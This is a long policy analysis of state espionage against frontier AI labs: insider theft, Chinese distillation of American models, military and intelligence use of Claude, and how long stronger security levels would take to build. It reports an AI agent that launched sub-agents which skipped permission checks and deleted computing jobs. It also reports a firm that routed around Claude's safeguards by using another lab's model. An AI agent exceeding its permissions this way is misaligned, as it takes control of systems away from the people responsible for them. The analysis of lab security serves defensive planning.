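Detection has also been slow or lucky. Ding copied files for most of a year and kept them for months before Google caught him. The investigation of D'iu began because a driver he had frightened called the police. The public learned about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI more than a year later, from people who talked to a reporter. A record assembled this way will miss careful spies. OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, a summary of a 2024 Axios report, quotes Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, as saying that even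 organisations that take the problem seriously "are still being successfully hacked and exploited".

There are also reasons to discount such warnings. Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email. Strider, an intelligence company, sells help against foreign spies, and its chief executive told the Financial Times that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. A lab that says foreign governments are after its models also implies that the models are worth stealing, which may help it with investors and with officials who might restrict its Chinese competitors. Prosecutors have an interest too, and in Ding's case they claimed more than the judge thought they had proved.

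A company that suffers a breach, however, usually has an interest in keeping quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. General warnings about espionage are therefore likely to go beyond the evidence while real incidents go unreported. The claims that deserve the most weight are those someone could be penalised for getting wrong, mainly court filings and disclosures to investors. Up to early December 2026, these sources contain one proven theft of AI know-how, though no state has been shown to be behind it, and one Russian operation against a company that is not a frontier lab. The claims about the Russian operation have not yet been tested in court.

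The 2024 emails remain the best public evidence of a state's interest in a frontier lab. If the Chinese government was behind them, its interest began by 2024 and possibly years earlier. The emails can't show how much that interest has grown since. Nothing in the public record looks like an operation of RAND's highest class, OC5, but a state that had mounted one against a lab would have taken great care to keep it secret.

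## Whether the interest is in value or in danger, and which came first

The known spying cases are too few, and the motives behind them too unclear, to show what foreign governments want from AI labs. Distillation has left a much fuller record, because labs can usually see the requests people send to their models. Most of that record concerns companies, but some of the people using American models appear to work for the Chinese military.

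### What Chinese companies copied

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI (America's electronic intelligence, cyber-defence and federal police agencies) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

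Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives figures for five companies that add up to about 190 million exchanges between March and July, most of them from Alibaba.

| Company | Abilities it sought | Exchanges with Claude |
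|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Software engineering, reasoning, customer service dialogue, creating images and characters | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Software engineering, mathematics, tool use | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Coding, reasoning, tool use | 13 million, disclosed in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, legal work, answering questions, creative and occupational writing | 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
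| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Reasoning, and later hacking | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| StepFun | Coding and carrying out tasks as an agent | No count published |

The counts come from Anthropic, and the list of abilities combines its reports with the agencies' advisory. The counts cover different periods, so the table is a poor guide to which company copies fastest. Some of the growth since February may also be due to better detection.

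Nearly everything in the middle column is something customers pay for. For the five companies other than Z.AI, the agencies mention no interest in weapons, pathogens or hacking. Some of the traffic was commercially useful without a training run. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in one ten-day period and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi.

The companies also wanted the newest models. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

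Zhipu is the clearest exception. Before it released GLM 5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles. They first tried to get solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then collected solutions from another American lab's AI and used Claude mainly as a grader. Zhipu may have wanted hacking ability for ordinary commercial reasons, such as testing a client's defences, but it is also one of the abilities for which OpenAI sets a danger threshold.

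A company can also acquire dangerous abilities without looking for them. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help another model develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on almost every task. Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in stopping the copying. But if the finding is right, a firm that copies Claude to sell a better coding assistant also gets some of Claude's dangerous abilities, without Anthropic's safeguards.

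### Companies and the Chinese state

These campaigns show what Chinese companies want, which may differ from what Chinese intelligence wants. The agencies say only that the copying went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", and a government can know about a practice without ordering it or receiving the results.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In the government documents, the state is promoting an industry by encouraging distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. The documents do not tell companies to distil American models. One request in DeepSeek's campaign did have a political purpose. DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably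 to train its own model to avoid those subjects. This also has a commercial explanation, since a chatbot that ignored the censorship rules could not stay on sale in China.

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments (AsiaOne). After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use and accused the United States of double standards, since some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

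The ministry has a point about the technique, which is legal and common. American developers also build on Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American firms basing products on Chinese open models. But Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China.

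Sources also disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' narrowing of the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which is compatible with either view.

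A small amount of copied data can be very useful. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a related argument from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, that the abilities of distilled models may not last as labs get better at stopping distillation.

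If distillation supplies most of what Chinese developers lack, their government would gain less from a break-in and has less reason to risk an operation against a lab's internal systems. Whatever distillation doesn't supply lies in weights and methods that customers cannot reach.

### What the Chinese military did with American models

Better evidence about the state comes from people who seem to work for it. Anthropic's September report describes three China-based operations that used Claude for military purposes.

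In one case, a user drafted a specification for a system that aims and times a ship's defences against torpedoes, along with a proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic thinks the user was linked to a defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy, but could not identify the organisation. Another user led a small team collecting public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers, and had Claude draft briefings meant for senior party, military or security officials.

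The remaining case has the strongest link to the armed forces. A user built software with about 16 modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. It ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts in order of priority for suppression. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and Patriot missile batteries. Account data linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Academy of Military Sciences.

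Outsiders can't check the account data behind these cases. Anthropic favours restrictions on China, which gives it a reason to publicise the cases, though doing so also means admitting that people used its product to design weapons. Chinese publications provide separate evidence. SentiSense's *Chinese Military Researchers Use US AI Models to Train Defense Systems* summarises another Reuters review, published on 31 July 2026, of more than 80 papers and patents. The review found PLA-linked researchers using the outputs of American models.

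Militaries may want AI capabilities that are neither commercial in the way a customer service bot is nor catastrophic in the labs' sense. Software for jamming a radar, for example, crosses none of Anthropic's thresholds.

The same is true of police work. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts with one office and an AI assistant, which together produced thousands of investigations a month. The Chinese government also used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's social media posts were and to choose targets for "control".

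State hackers were using Claude by late 2025. *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reports on an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in which AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In 2026 Anthropic caught a group it connects with Russian espionage using Claude to run much of an operation against more than 20 organisations. The group was particularly interested in Ukraine's government and military drones.

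Some state institutions are also interested in subjects much closer to a catastrophic threshold. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few involved biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. In one case, researchers planned work at a military institute on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic does not name the country or accuse the researchers of intending harm.

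Together, the cases support the claim that states want models for their usefulness, if that includes fighting wars, spying and watching citizens. This is closest to the military motive Ladish and Heim described in 2022. The cases do not support a neat division between a period when states want valuable models and a later one when they want dangerous models, because a model that can run a hacking campaign is both.

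Some state users did not know they were using Claude. One person probably affiliated with the PLA loaded surveillance footage of a single individual into what seemed to be Moonshot's Kimi, and Moonshot forwarded the request to Anthropic. This shows demand for capable AI but no particular interest in an American lab.

The other is that all these people were users, and someone who can use a model through a reseller has less reason to steal it. But a military planner would surely prefer a model on a private computer that no American company can monitor or switch off. Anthropic found out about the Taiwan scenario from the user's own work with Claude, and then banned the accounts. The user with links to the Academy of Military Sciences already ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

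Stronger safeguards may add to that motive. A lab that decides its model is dangerous usually restricts what customers can do with it, as Zhipu discovered with Fable. The lab could not enforce those restrictions on a stolen copy. So a model that crosses a danger threshold could become more attractive to steal, even for a state that already wanted it for ordinary military work.

### Which came first

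To tell whether attempted theft or dangerous capabilities came first, we need a date for each. The obvious date for theft is the first known attempt to take something from a lab's AI work. For dangerous capabilities, it is the day the lab first treated one of its models as having reached a threshold for them.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced on 17 July that the company would treat the new agent as High in biology and chemistry, and Fortune (2025) confirms that this was OpenAI's first product with that rating. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026).

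It is harder to say when the copying of each lab's models began, because the dates in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, before Anthropic released the first Claude 4 models in May. GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, later than "mid-2025" suggests.

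DeepSeek updated both of its models after their first release, so the later data may have gone into newer versions. The agencies may also have merged lists from different periods. Either way, there is little doubt that the copying happened. Anthropic traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters.

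The errors matter for the start date. Of the twelve models, only those in OpenAI's GPT-4 family were available in late 2024. The earliest Claude model on DeepSeek's list is Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The agencies may have evidence of earlier copying from Anthropic, but they do not list it.

| Lab | First known targeting of its AI work | First attempt with a suspected state link | First threshold declaration |
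|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2022, when an engineer began copying designs for chips and data centres | None shown | No earlier than May 2024, when Google DeepMind first published thresholds |
| OpenAI | Early 2023, when a hacker broke into a staff forum | Spring 2024, malicious emails to staff | 17 July 2025 (biology and chemistry); 5 February 2026 (cybersecurity) |
| Anthropic | Between February and mid-2025, when DeepSeek copied Claude 3.7's outputs | None with a known date | May 2025 (chemical and biological weapons) |

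OpenAI's row fits the prediction best. The break-in came about two and a half years before the company's first High rating, and the emails from a suspected Chinese group about 14 months before. Anthropic's row doesn't show which came first, because its declaration falls inside the period when the copying began. At Google the theft clearly came first, but no court has found that the thief was working for a state.

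The public evidence that a state was interested before a lab declared dangerous capabilities is mainly one failed email campaign, by a group that may or may not have worked for the Chinese government. This evidence is consistent with the central claim but far from enough to establish it.

### What the dates can't settle

The order is partly an accident of when the labs wrote their rules. None of the three had published a dangerous-capability threshold before September 2023, so any earlier incident necessarily came before a model could be declared to have crossed one. Google, for example, had no framework in May 2022 for declaring a model dangerous.

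A declaration is also a poor guide to when danger begins. Both first declarations were precautions, so the danger may have arrived later than the table suggests. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that its agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had clearly been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer say this about its newest ones. For that kind of danger, the gap between the 2024 emails and the first serious doubt could be up to two years.

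With hacking, the error may go the other way. The public learned in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had been using Claude in an espionage campaign. OpenAI was still rating its models below High for cybersecurity, and its first High rating came nearly three months later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but short of the threshold. The two companies' models differ, and Anthropic has no hacking threshold that the campaign could have crossed. Still, a table built from declarations would put interest before danger, even though the hackers were already doing damage.

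Undetected cases would probably move the dates in the first column earlier, which would strengthen the evidence that interest came first. We might still not know how strong that interest was. A few malicious emails and a thousand-person operation would each count as the first targeting, but a lab would need very different defences against them.

Interest and capability grow together. Chinese companies copied more from Claude as it improved, and they moved to each new model when it appeared. Better reasoning makes a model more useful to a bank, an air force and a weapons designer at about the same time. If both interest and capability rise steadily, which one crosses its threshold first depends heavily on where we set the thresholds. If OpenAI had set a lower threshold for danger, it would have declared danger earlier, and the order might have been reversed even if spies had done nothing differently.

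This also makes the two schedules more similar than they seem. If the same improvements drive both, a lab that tracks its models' general ability learns something about how attractive they are to a foreign state, but not about whether that state has noticed.

### The thresholds still ahead

For some kinds of danger, which came first is now a historical question, because Anthropic and OpenAI already treat some of their models as past the first thresholds. A lab setting a security schedule today has to think about the next thresholds, such as designing new biological weapons or automating AI research, which Anthropic thinks plausible as soon as early 2027. OpenAI said when it released GPT-5.3-Codex that the model did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

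Some interest has clearly come before AI reaches these thresholds. Companies that want to build better models already value help with AI research, well before an AI can do all of it. Alibaba used Claude to develop its training environments and investigate new model designs, and the Chinese company SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. The Chinese military already has researchers who know what American models can do for them.

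Nobody has shown publicly whether the Chinese leadership, or any other government, wants such a model enough to give top priority to stealing it. The distillation record will become less useful for judging this if the most important models stay inside the labs. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. A government that wanted an unreleased model like these would have to build an equivalent or get into the lab.

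## How far the labs are from stopping a state, and how long the rest would take

A government that tried to break into OpenAI or Anthropic today would probably face defences built to stop criminals. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, on which protection against states begins at SL4.

The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

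### How good the ratings are

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews. Faisal relays its objection that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

An outside reviewer can get a rating wrong, because a company may have good defences that it never mentions in public, or may have announced controls that its staff often bypass. Hidden weaknesses are probably the bigger problem, since a thief may need only one. A reviewer with full access might find better defences than expected, but would also find forgotten copies and old passwords.

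Even a lab that fully met SL3 would not be ready for an attack by a state, so the dispute is narrower than it sounds. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that defending against the most capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it added that no other frontier developer met that standard either. Anthropic is credible about its own weaknesses, since a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to invent them. It knows much less about its competitors' defences, and it has an interest in saying that they are no better.

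Anthropic's February report uses "sophisticated insiders" to mean anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, even if they are not trained spies. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop a dishonest employee with real access, so Anthropic's own account of its defences suggests a rating slightly below SL3.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she thinks they need to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give employees less access. Rosen also wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist help.

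Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, saw a mismatch between what AI companies say about AI's risks and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". If she is right, the labs could close part of the security gap fairly soon by spending more. Money would help less where a lab needs hardware that nobody makes yet.

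The newspaper's ratings cover only two companies. Lisa Thiergart gave a broader estimate in her May 2025 talk *Security*. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to prepare the strongest level of protection. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun some SL4 work and others were much further behind. She did not say where Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI stood. Google DeepMind's published framework sets a minimum security level for its models but does not rate its actual defences.

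Ladish's guess in 2024, Thiergart's in 2025 and the reviews in 2026 all put leading labs near SL3. The first two are informal opinions, too rough to show small improvements. The labs may also have improved without moving up a level, because RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops, and attackers get better too.

Anthropic expects it to become harder to stop a state from stealing its model weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote in its August report that it keeps adding computing sites from suppliers whose security varies, and that AI models are improving faster than defences. It also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder.

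AI may already be changing the attacks. According to a New York Times report from the same day as the ratings, American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-driven tool called Artex against several government agencies. Reuters relayed this report but could not verify it either. The hackers reportedly reached sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. Those agencies have defended themselves against foreign spies for decades, so a lab that copied their defences might still not be safe. Artex can also attack many organisations in quick succession, which may let a state run more operations than RAND assumed in 2024.

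The labs now also have discoveries that spies would want. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Such discoveries could help intelligence services read other countries' messages, which is a large part of their work. Faisal notes that, according to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A mathematical method may fit in a short document, so controls that stop people moving huge files would not protect it.

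### What the labs have done so far

Much of the visible security effort has gone into hiring and physical security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. Constantin, citing an earlier Financial Times report, writes that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It also keeps its private meeting rooms separate from the public ones.

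Anthropic has recruited people from the American intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Most of these steps belong at about level 3 on RAND's scales. Watching staff for signs of theft is an SL3 measure. Meta's building resembles the formal compartments of ISL3, the matching level for algorithmic insights. OpenAI's closed areas make it harder to overhear a conversation or read a screen. An advisory council fits no level because it stops no attack by itself, though its members may know what a foreign service would try.

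These measures can fail. OpenAI had employed Mahairas for about a year when it found the recorder in its conference room, though the company says it had been there for only a few days.

Anthropic has published more detail about its technical defences. Its February report lists ten controls, including requirements that a second employee approve access to the weights, that staff computers run only approved programs, and that users of the most powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. A stolen password alone should not be enough to carry out sensitive operations, because Anthropic's systems reject those that come from outside approved network locations.

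One of the ten controls, a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, comes close to SL4. Stealing five terabytes of model weights would take about 11 hours at one gigabit per second, but about 46 days at ten megabits per second, which gives the lab much longer to notice. RAND's SL4 uses hardware to enforce such a limit. Anthropic describes its own as a network-level restriction, which an intruder who took over the network equipment might be able to lift.

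Anthropic already had the data limit and the second approval when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The August 2026 report lists the same ten controls as the February one, which suggests that the company spent those months improving them rather than adding a major new defence. It's hard to judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six.

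The August report also describes two incidents that help explain why a reviewer might hesitate to award SL3. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models. These included the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they did not reach any weights. But a foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw could have queried an unreleased model without stealing it.

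In the other incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI, so its monitoring missed the agents and it learned about them from the deletion. The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped this, but it still does not monitor every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters. A careful intruder would copy files without deleting anything, so no damage would reveal the theft.

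### How long the missing protection would take

Estimates for SL5 cluster around 2028 and 2029. Ladish's five years of research, counted from February 2024, would end in early 2029. In May 2025 Thiergart said the Task Force wanted to make SL5 possible within three years, by May 2028. She also thought that the work needed to happen in one to two years, because AGI might arrive that soon, and that it had started about three years late. The target in the Task Force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is now 2028 or 2029.

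The agreement between these dates is weak evidence because both estimates build on RAND's work. The Task Force's date is a goal, and it assumes that companies start preparing now. Ladish estimated only how long the research would take, and construction could take longer still.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is roughly consistent with these estimates. But the company thinks its models could start to automate top-level research in early 2027, more than a year before the earliest of the SL5 dates.

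None of these dates is for SL4. Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together. If so, a company could reach SL4 largely on its own, and might do so considerably sooner.

Anthropic's work on ASL-3 protections gives a rough idea of the pace, though the standard covers only non-state attackers. Anthropic first committed to the protections in September 2023 and activated them 20 months later. Staff may have done most of the work in the last few months, so 20 months is an upper limit on how long it took. In early 2026 Anthropic concluded that the standard had proved feasible.

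Individual measures vary much more in how long they take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes measures a lab can adopt quickly from secure hardware supply chains and facilities, which take years. Companies seldom publish how long a single measure took, so the sorting below is partly judgement. It relies on Anthropic's record and deadlines, and on the items the Task Force thinks must start early.

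| Time needed | Measures | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Closing a known hole, issuing hardware security keys, reducing the number of people with access to weights, requiring frequent logins | Mostly a decision, since the products already exist |
| Months | Second approval for access, separate networks for sensitive work, central monitoring, closed office areas | Many teams have to change how they work |
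| One to two years | A broad hardening programme, such as ASL-3 or the improvements Anthropic wants to make by July 2027 | The lab has many small weaknesses to find and fix |
| Several years | Isolated facilities, chips that resist physical attack, trustworthy suppliers, staff vetting that can catch foreign agents | The lab depends on builders, chipmakers and governments |

### Why the slow measures are slow

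Some of the hardware for SL5 does not exist yet. A suitable AI chip would keep the weights isolated from the rest of the machine and run only approved code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do part of this, but they rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. Commercial products of this kind also aren't designed to withstand an attacker with physical access.

Current chips also cannot detect when somebody combines several permitted operations to smuggle data out. In 2024 researchers demonstrated a design called Ascend-CC, which can check the sequence of tasks and whose security does not depend on the main processor. A chipmaker would still have to turn such research into a product and manufacture enough of it for a large cluster.

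Connecting secure sites is another unsolved problem. If engineers cannot make fast links between them safe enough, staff will have to move large amounts of data on physical disks. A lab might then be unable to train one model across several distant data centres.

Buildings take a long time to secure because a lab has to decide on their security before construction. Adding shielding or separate secure areas later would mean taking expensive chips out of service. Anthropic has begun to build its own data centres, and in October 2026 it added their physical security to its goals. It has less control over the buildings where it rents computing power.

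Anthropic's prototype of extreme security is still far from such a building. The company's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to simulate isolated networks "at very small scale", with a few limited remote connections. Anthropic said it took on the project because the best-resourced attackers might target it "at some point in the future", which suggests that it was not treating such attacks as a present problem.

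The supply chain for AI chips and servers takes years to change because their parts come from many countries. Thiergart said there was no time to move production to the United States. Labs would instead need compensating controls, which are extra protections that limit the harm if a supplier has tampered with a part. For instance, a lab could use a device from a different manufacturer to check all data leaving a server, though someone would first have to develop and test that device.

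Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the industry, and says that a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. Some of them may be hard to replace. She therefore wants a new vetting system that would let foreign researchers qualify. A company cannot build a good one alone, because governments hold much of the information about who works for a foreign intelligence service. The classified threat assessments that Rosen requests would help.

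Researchers would also have to accept a very different working life. Thiergart thinks compartments as strict as those in secret government programmes would reduce the labs' productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. An executive can announce such rules in a day, but employees who dislike them can leave for a competitor.

Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running models for customers at all. If it couldn't, it would lose all its revenue from any model it protected at that level. A company might accept that restriction for a model it uses only for its own research, but would be unlikely to accept it for its main product.

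### The Task Force's progress in 2026

Most of the Task Force's visible progress has been in drafting documents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* counts more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and data centre operators. Thiergart had put the number at about 40 in May 2025. The group published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and updated it in June. The standard contains 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, because labs must plan these years ahead.

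The group wrote the standard as an overlay, a specialised version of a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American government's standards institute. Labs and suppliers that already follow the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add.

The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. A lab would prepare its buildings, hardware and staff in advance but put off the most disruptive rules until it needed them, which would be much less of a burden than working under SL5 from the start. But this plan gives no protection during the wait, and a spy who got in before the switch might still be there afterwards.

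Government guidance is also at an early stage. NIST (2026) published an agenda for a July 2026 workshop that includes talks by Thiergart on the SL5 overlay and by RAND's Jair Aguirre on a standard for SL3. Later in July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) released a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for public comment, more than two years after RAND described the five security levels. The draft compares AI data centres with older supercomputers to find gaps in their security.

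AI may shorten some of the work. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders it pays to find them. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Similar tools could speed up ordinary network hardening, although finding weaknesses in a company's network is a different task. They would also help attackers, and could do little to speed up construction or persuade researchers to move to a remote site.

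## What each view implies for a security schedule

Each view of state espionage gives a lab a different governing date, meaning the day by which a defence has to work. The latest day the lab can start on that defence follows from it:

latest start = governing date − lead time

The threshold schedule sets its deadline at the day when a theft would become catastrophic. The interest schedule sets it at that day or the day a capable state starts trying, whichever comes first. A sceptic who thinks top-tier states will get in anyway would set no deadline for SL5 and would pay only for defences that stop other attackers.

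Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab with private investment needs up to three years to reach SL4. If it takes the full three years and theft becomes catastrophic at the end of 2030, a lab on a threshold schedule can wait until the end of 2027 to start. On an interest schedule, if a state is already trying to steal from the lab in December 2026, the lab needed to start by December 2023 or earlier.

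At least one state is probably trying to spy on AI labs. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' models, research and people, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency named no country or incident. It was also denying reports that it was slowing the technology down, so it had a reason to stress the threat. But it has access to intelligence that neither the labs nor the public can see.

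It is too late to avoid an exposure period, so the practical question is how to shorten it. A lab that starts on SL4 today and needs three years is exposed until December 2029, and each month of delay adds another month. For SL5, Gekker and colleagues estimate at least five years even with government help. A lab starting today would therefore reach SL5 at the end of 2031 at the earliest, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

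One way to shorten the period is to start with small facilities. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the American government pilot secure facilities that can run models but not do their main training. A lab could move a model there if it discovered the model's importance only after training it. This might protect one model years before a lab could protect a whole training cluster, though the model would have been exposed during training. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a similar pilot to find out whether the measures are feasible and what they cost.

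Governments can also try to make attacks rarer during the wait. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to commit itself to consequences, such as sanctions, for anyone who steals model weights or sabotages AI infrastructure. This needs no new technology, so it could take effect sooner than a new building could be finished. However, American officials can usually work out who carried out a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove this publicly, and a state that expects to be able to deny a theft has less reason to fear the consequences.

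### What an early start is worth

An invented example compares the two schedules. Suppose a lab faces a 20% chance of theft each year without strong security and a 5% chance with it. A theft does 1 unit of harm before the lab's models cross the danger threshold and 10 units afterwards. The lab looks four years ahead and expects its models to cross the threshold at the start of year 4. The expected harm in any year is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm it would do.

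| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast right, strong security from year 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Forecast right, strong security from year 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Threshold comes a year early, strong security from year 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Threshold comes a year early, strong security from year 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

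Early hardening reduces the expected loss from theft by 0.3 units if the forecast is right and by 1.65 if the threshold comes a year early. The two plans differ only in years 2 and 3, when early hardening lowers the chance of theft by 15 percentage points each year. The reduction is therefore 0.15 times the sum of the losses a theft would cause in those two years, which is 1 + 1 if the forecast is right and 1 + 10 if the threshold comes early.

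If p is the probability that the threshold comes a year early, the expected saving from early hardening is 0.3 + 1.35p. At p = 1/3, the saving is 0.75 units, of which 0.45 is insurance against a wrong forecast. The insurance makes up most of the value whenever p is above about 22%. A probability that high seems plausible, given how much trouble the labs have had telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold comes late, early hardening still saves 0.3.

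The table leaves out the burdens of security, such as slower research. If these burdens amount to 0.2 units a year, two extra years of security add 0.4 units. A lab certain of its forecast should then wait, because the extra years would save only 0.3 units. But a lab that sees even an 8% chance of an early threshold should not wait.

The answer changes if security lowers the yearly chance of theft only from 20% to 15%, which is closer to what the critic on LessWrong would expect against a top-tier state. Early hardening then saves 0.1 units if the forecast is right and 0.55 if the threshold comes a year early. At a cost of 0.4, it is worthwhile only if the lab thinks the chance of an early threshold is at least two in three. The case for starting early therefore depends heavily on how well the strongest measures work, which RAND's experts disagreed about.

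The sum leaves out intruders who stay until year 4 and stolen insights that go into later models, both of which favour an early start. It also leaves out sabotage. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that a rival that has caught up has more reason to sabotage a lab, because one that loses even a few weeks when AI starts to automate research might never recover.

Some of the omitted factors favour waiting, such as the harm from slower safety research and the chance that defences built early will need replacing as attackers improve.

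The early plan is harder than it looks because strong security takes time to build. If it takes three years, a lab that wants it by the start of year 4 has to begin work at the start of year 1. To have it by the start of year 2, the lab would have had to begin two years before the example starts.

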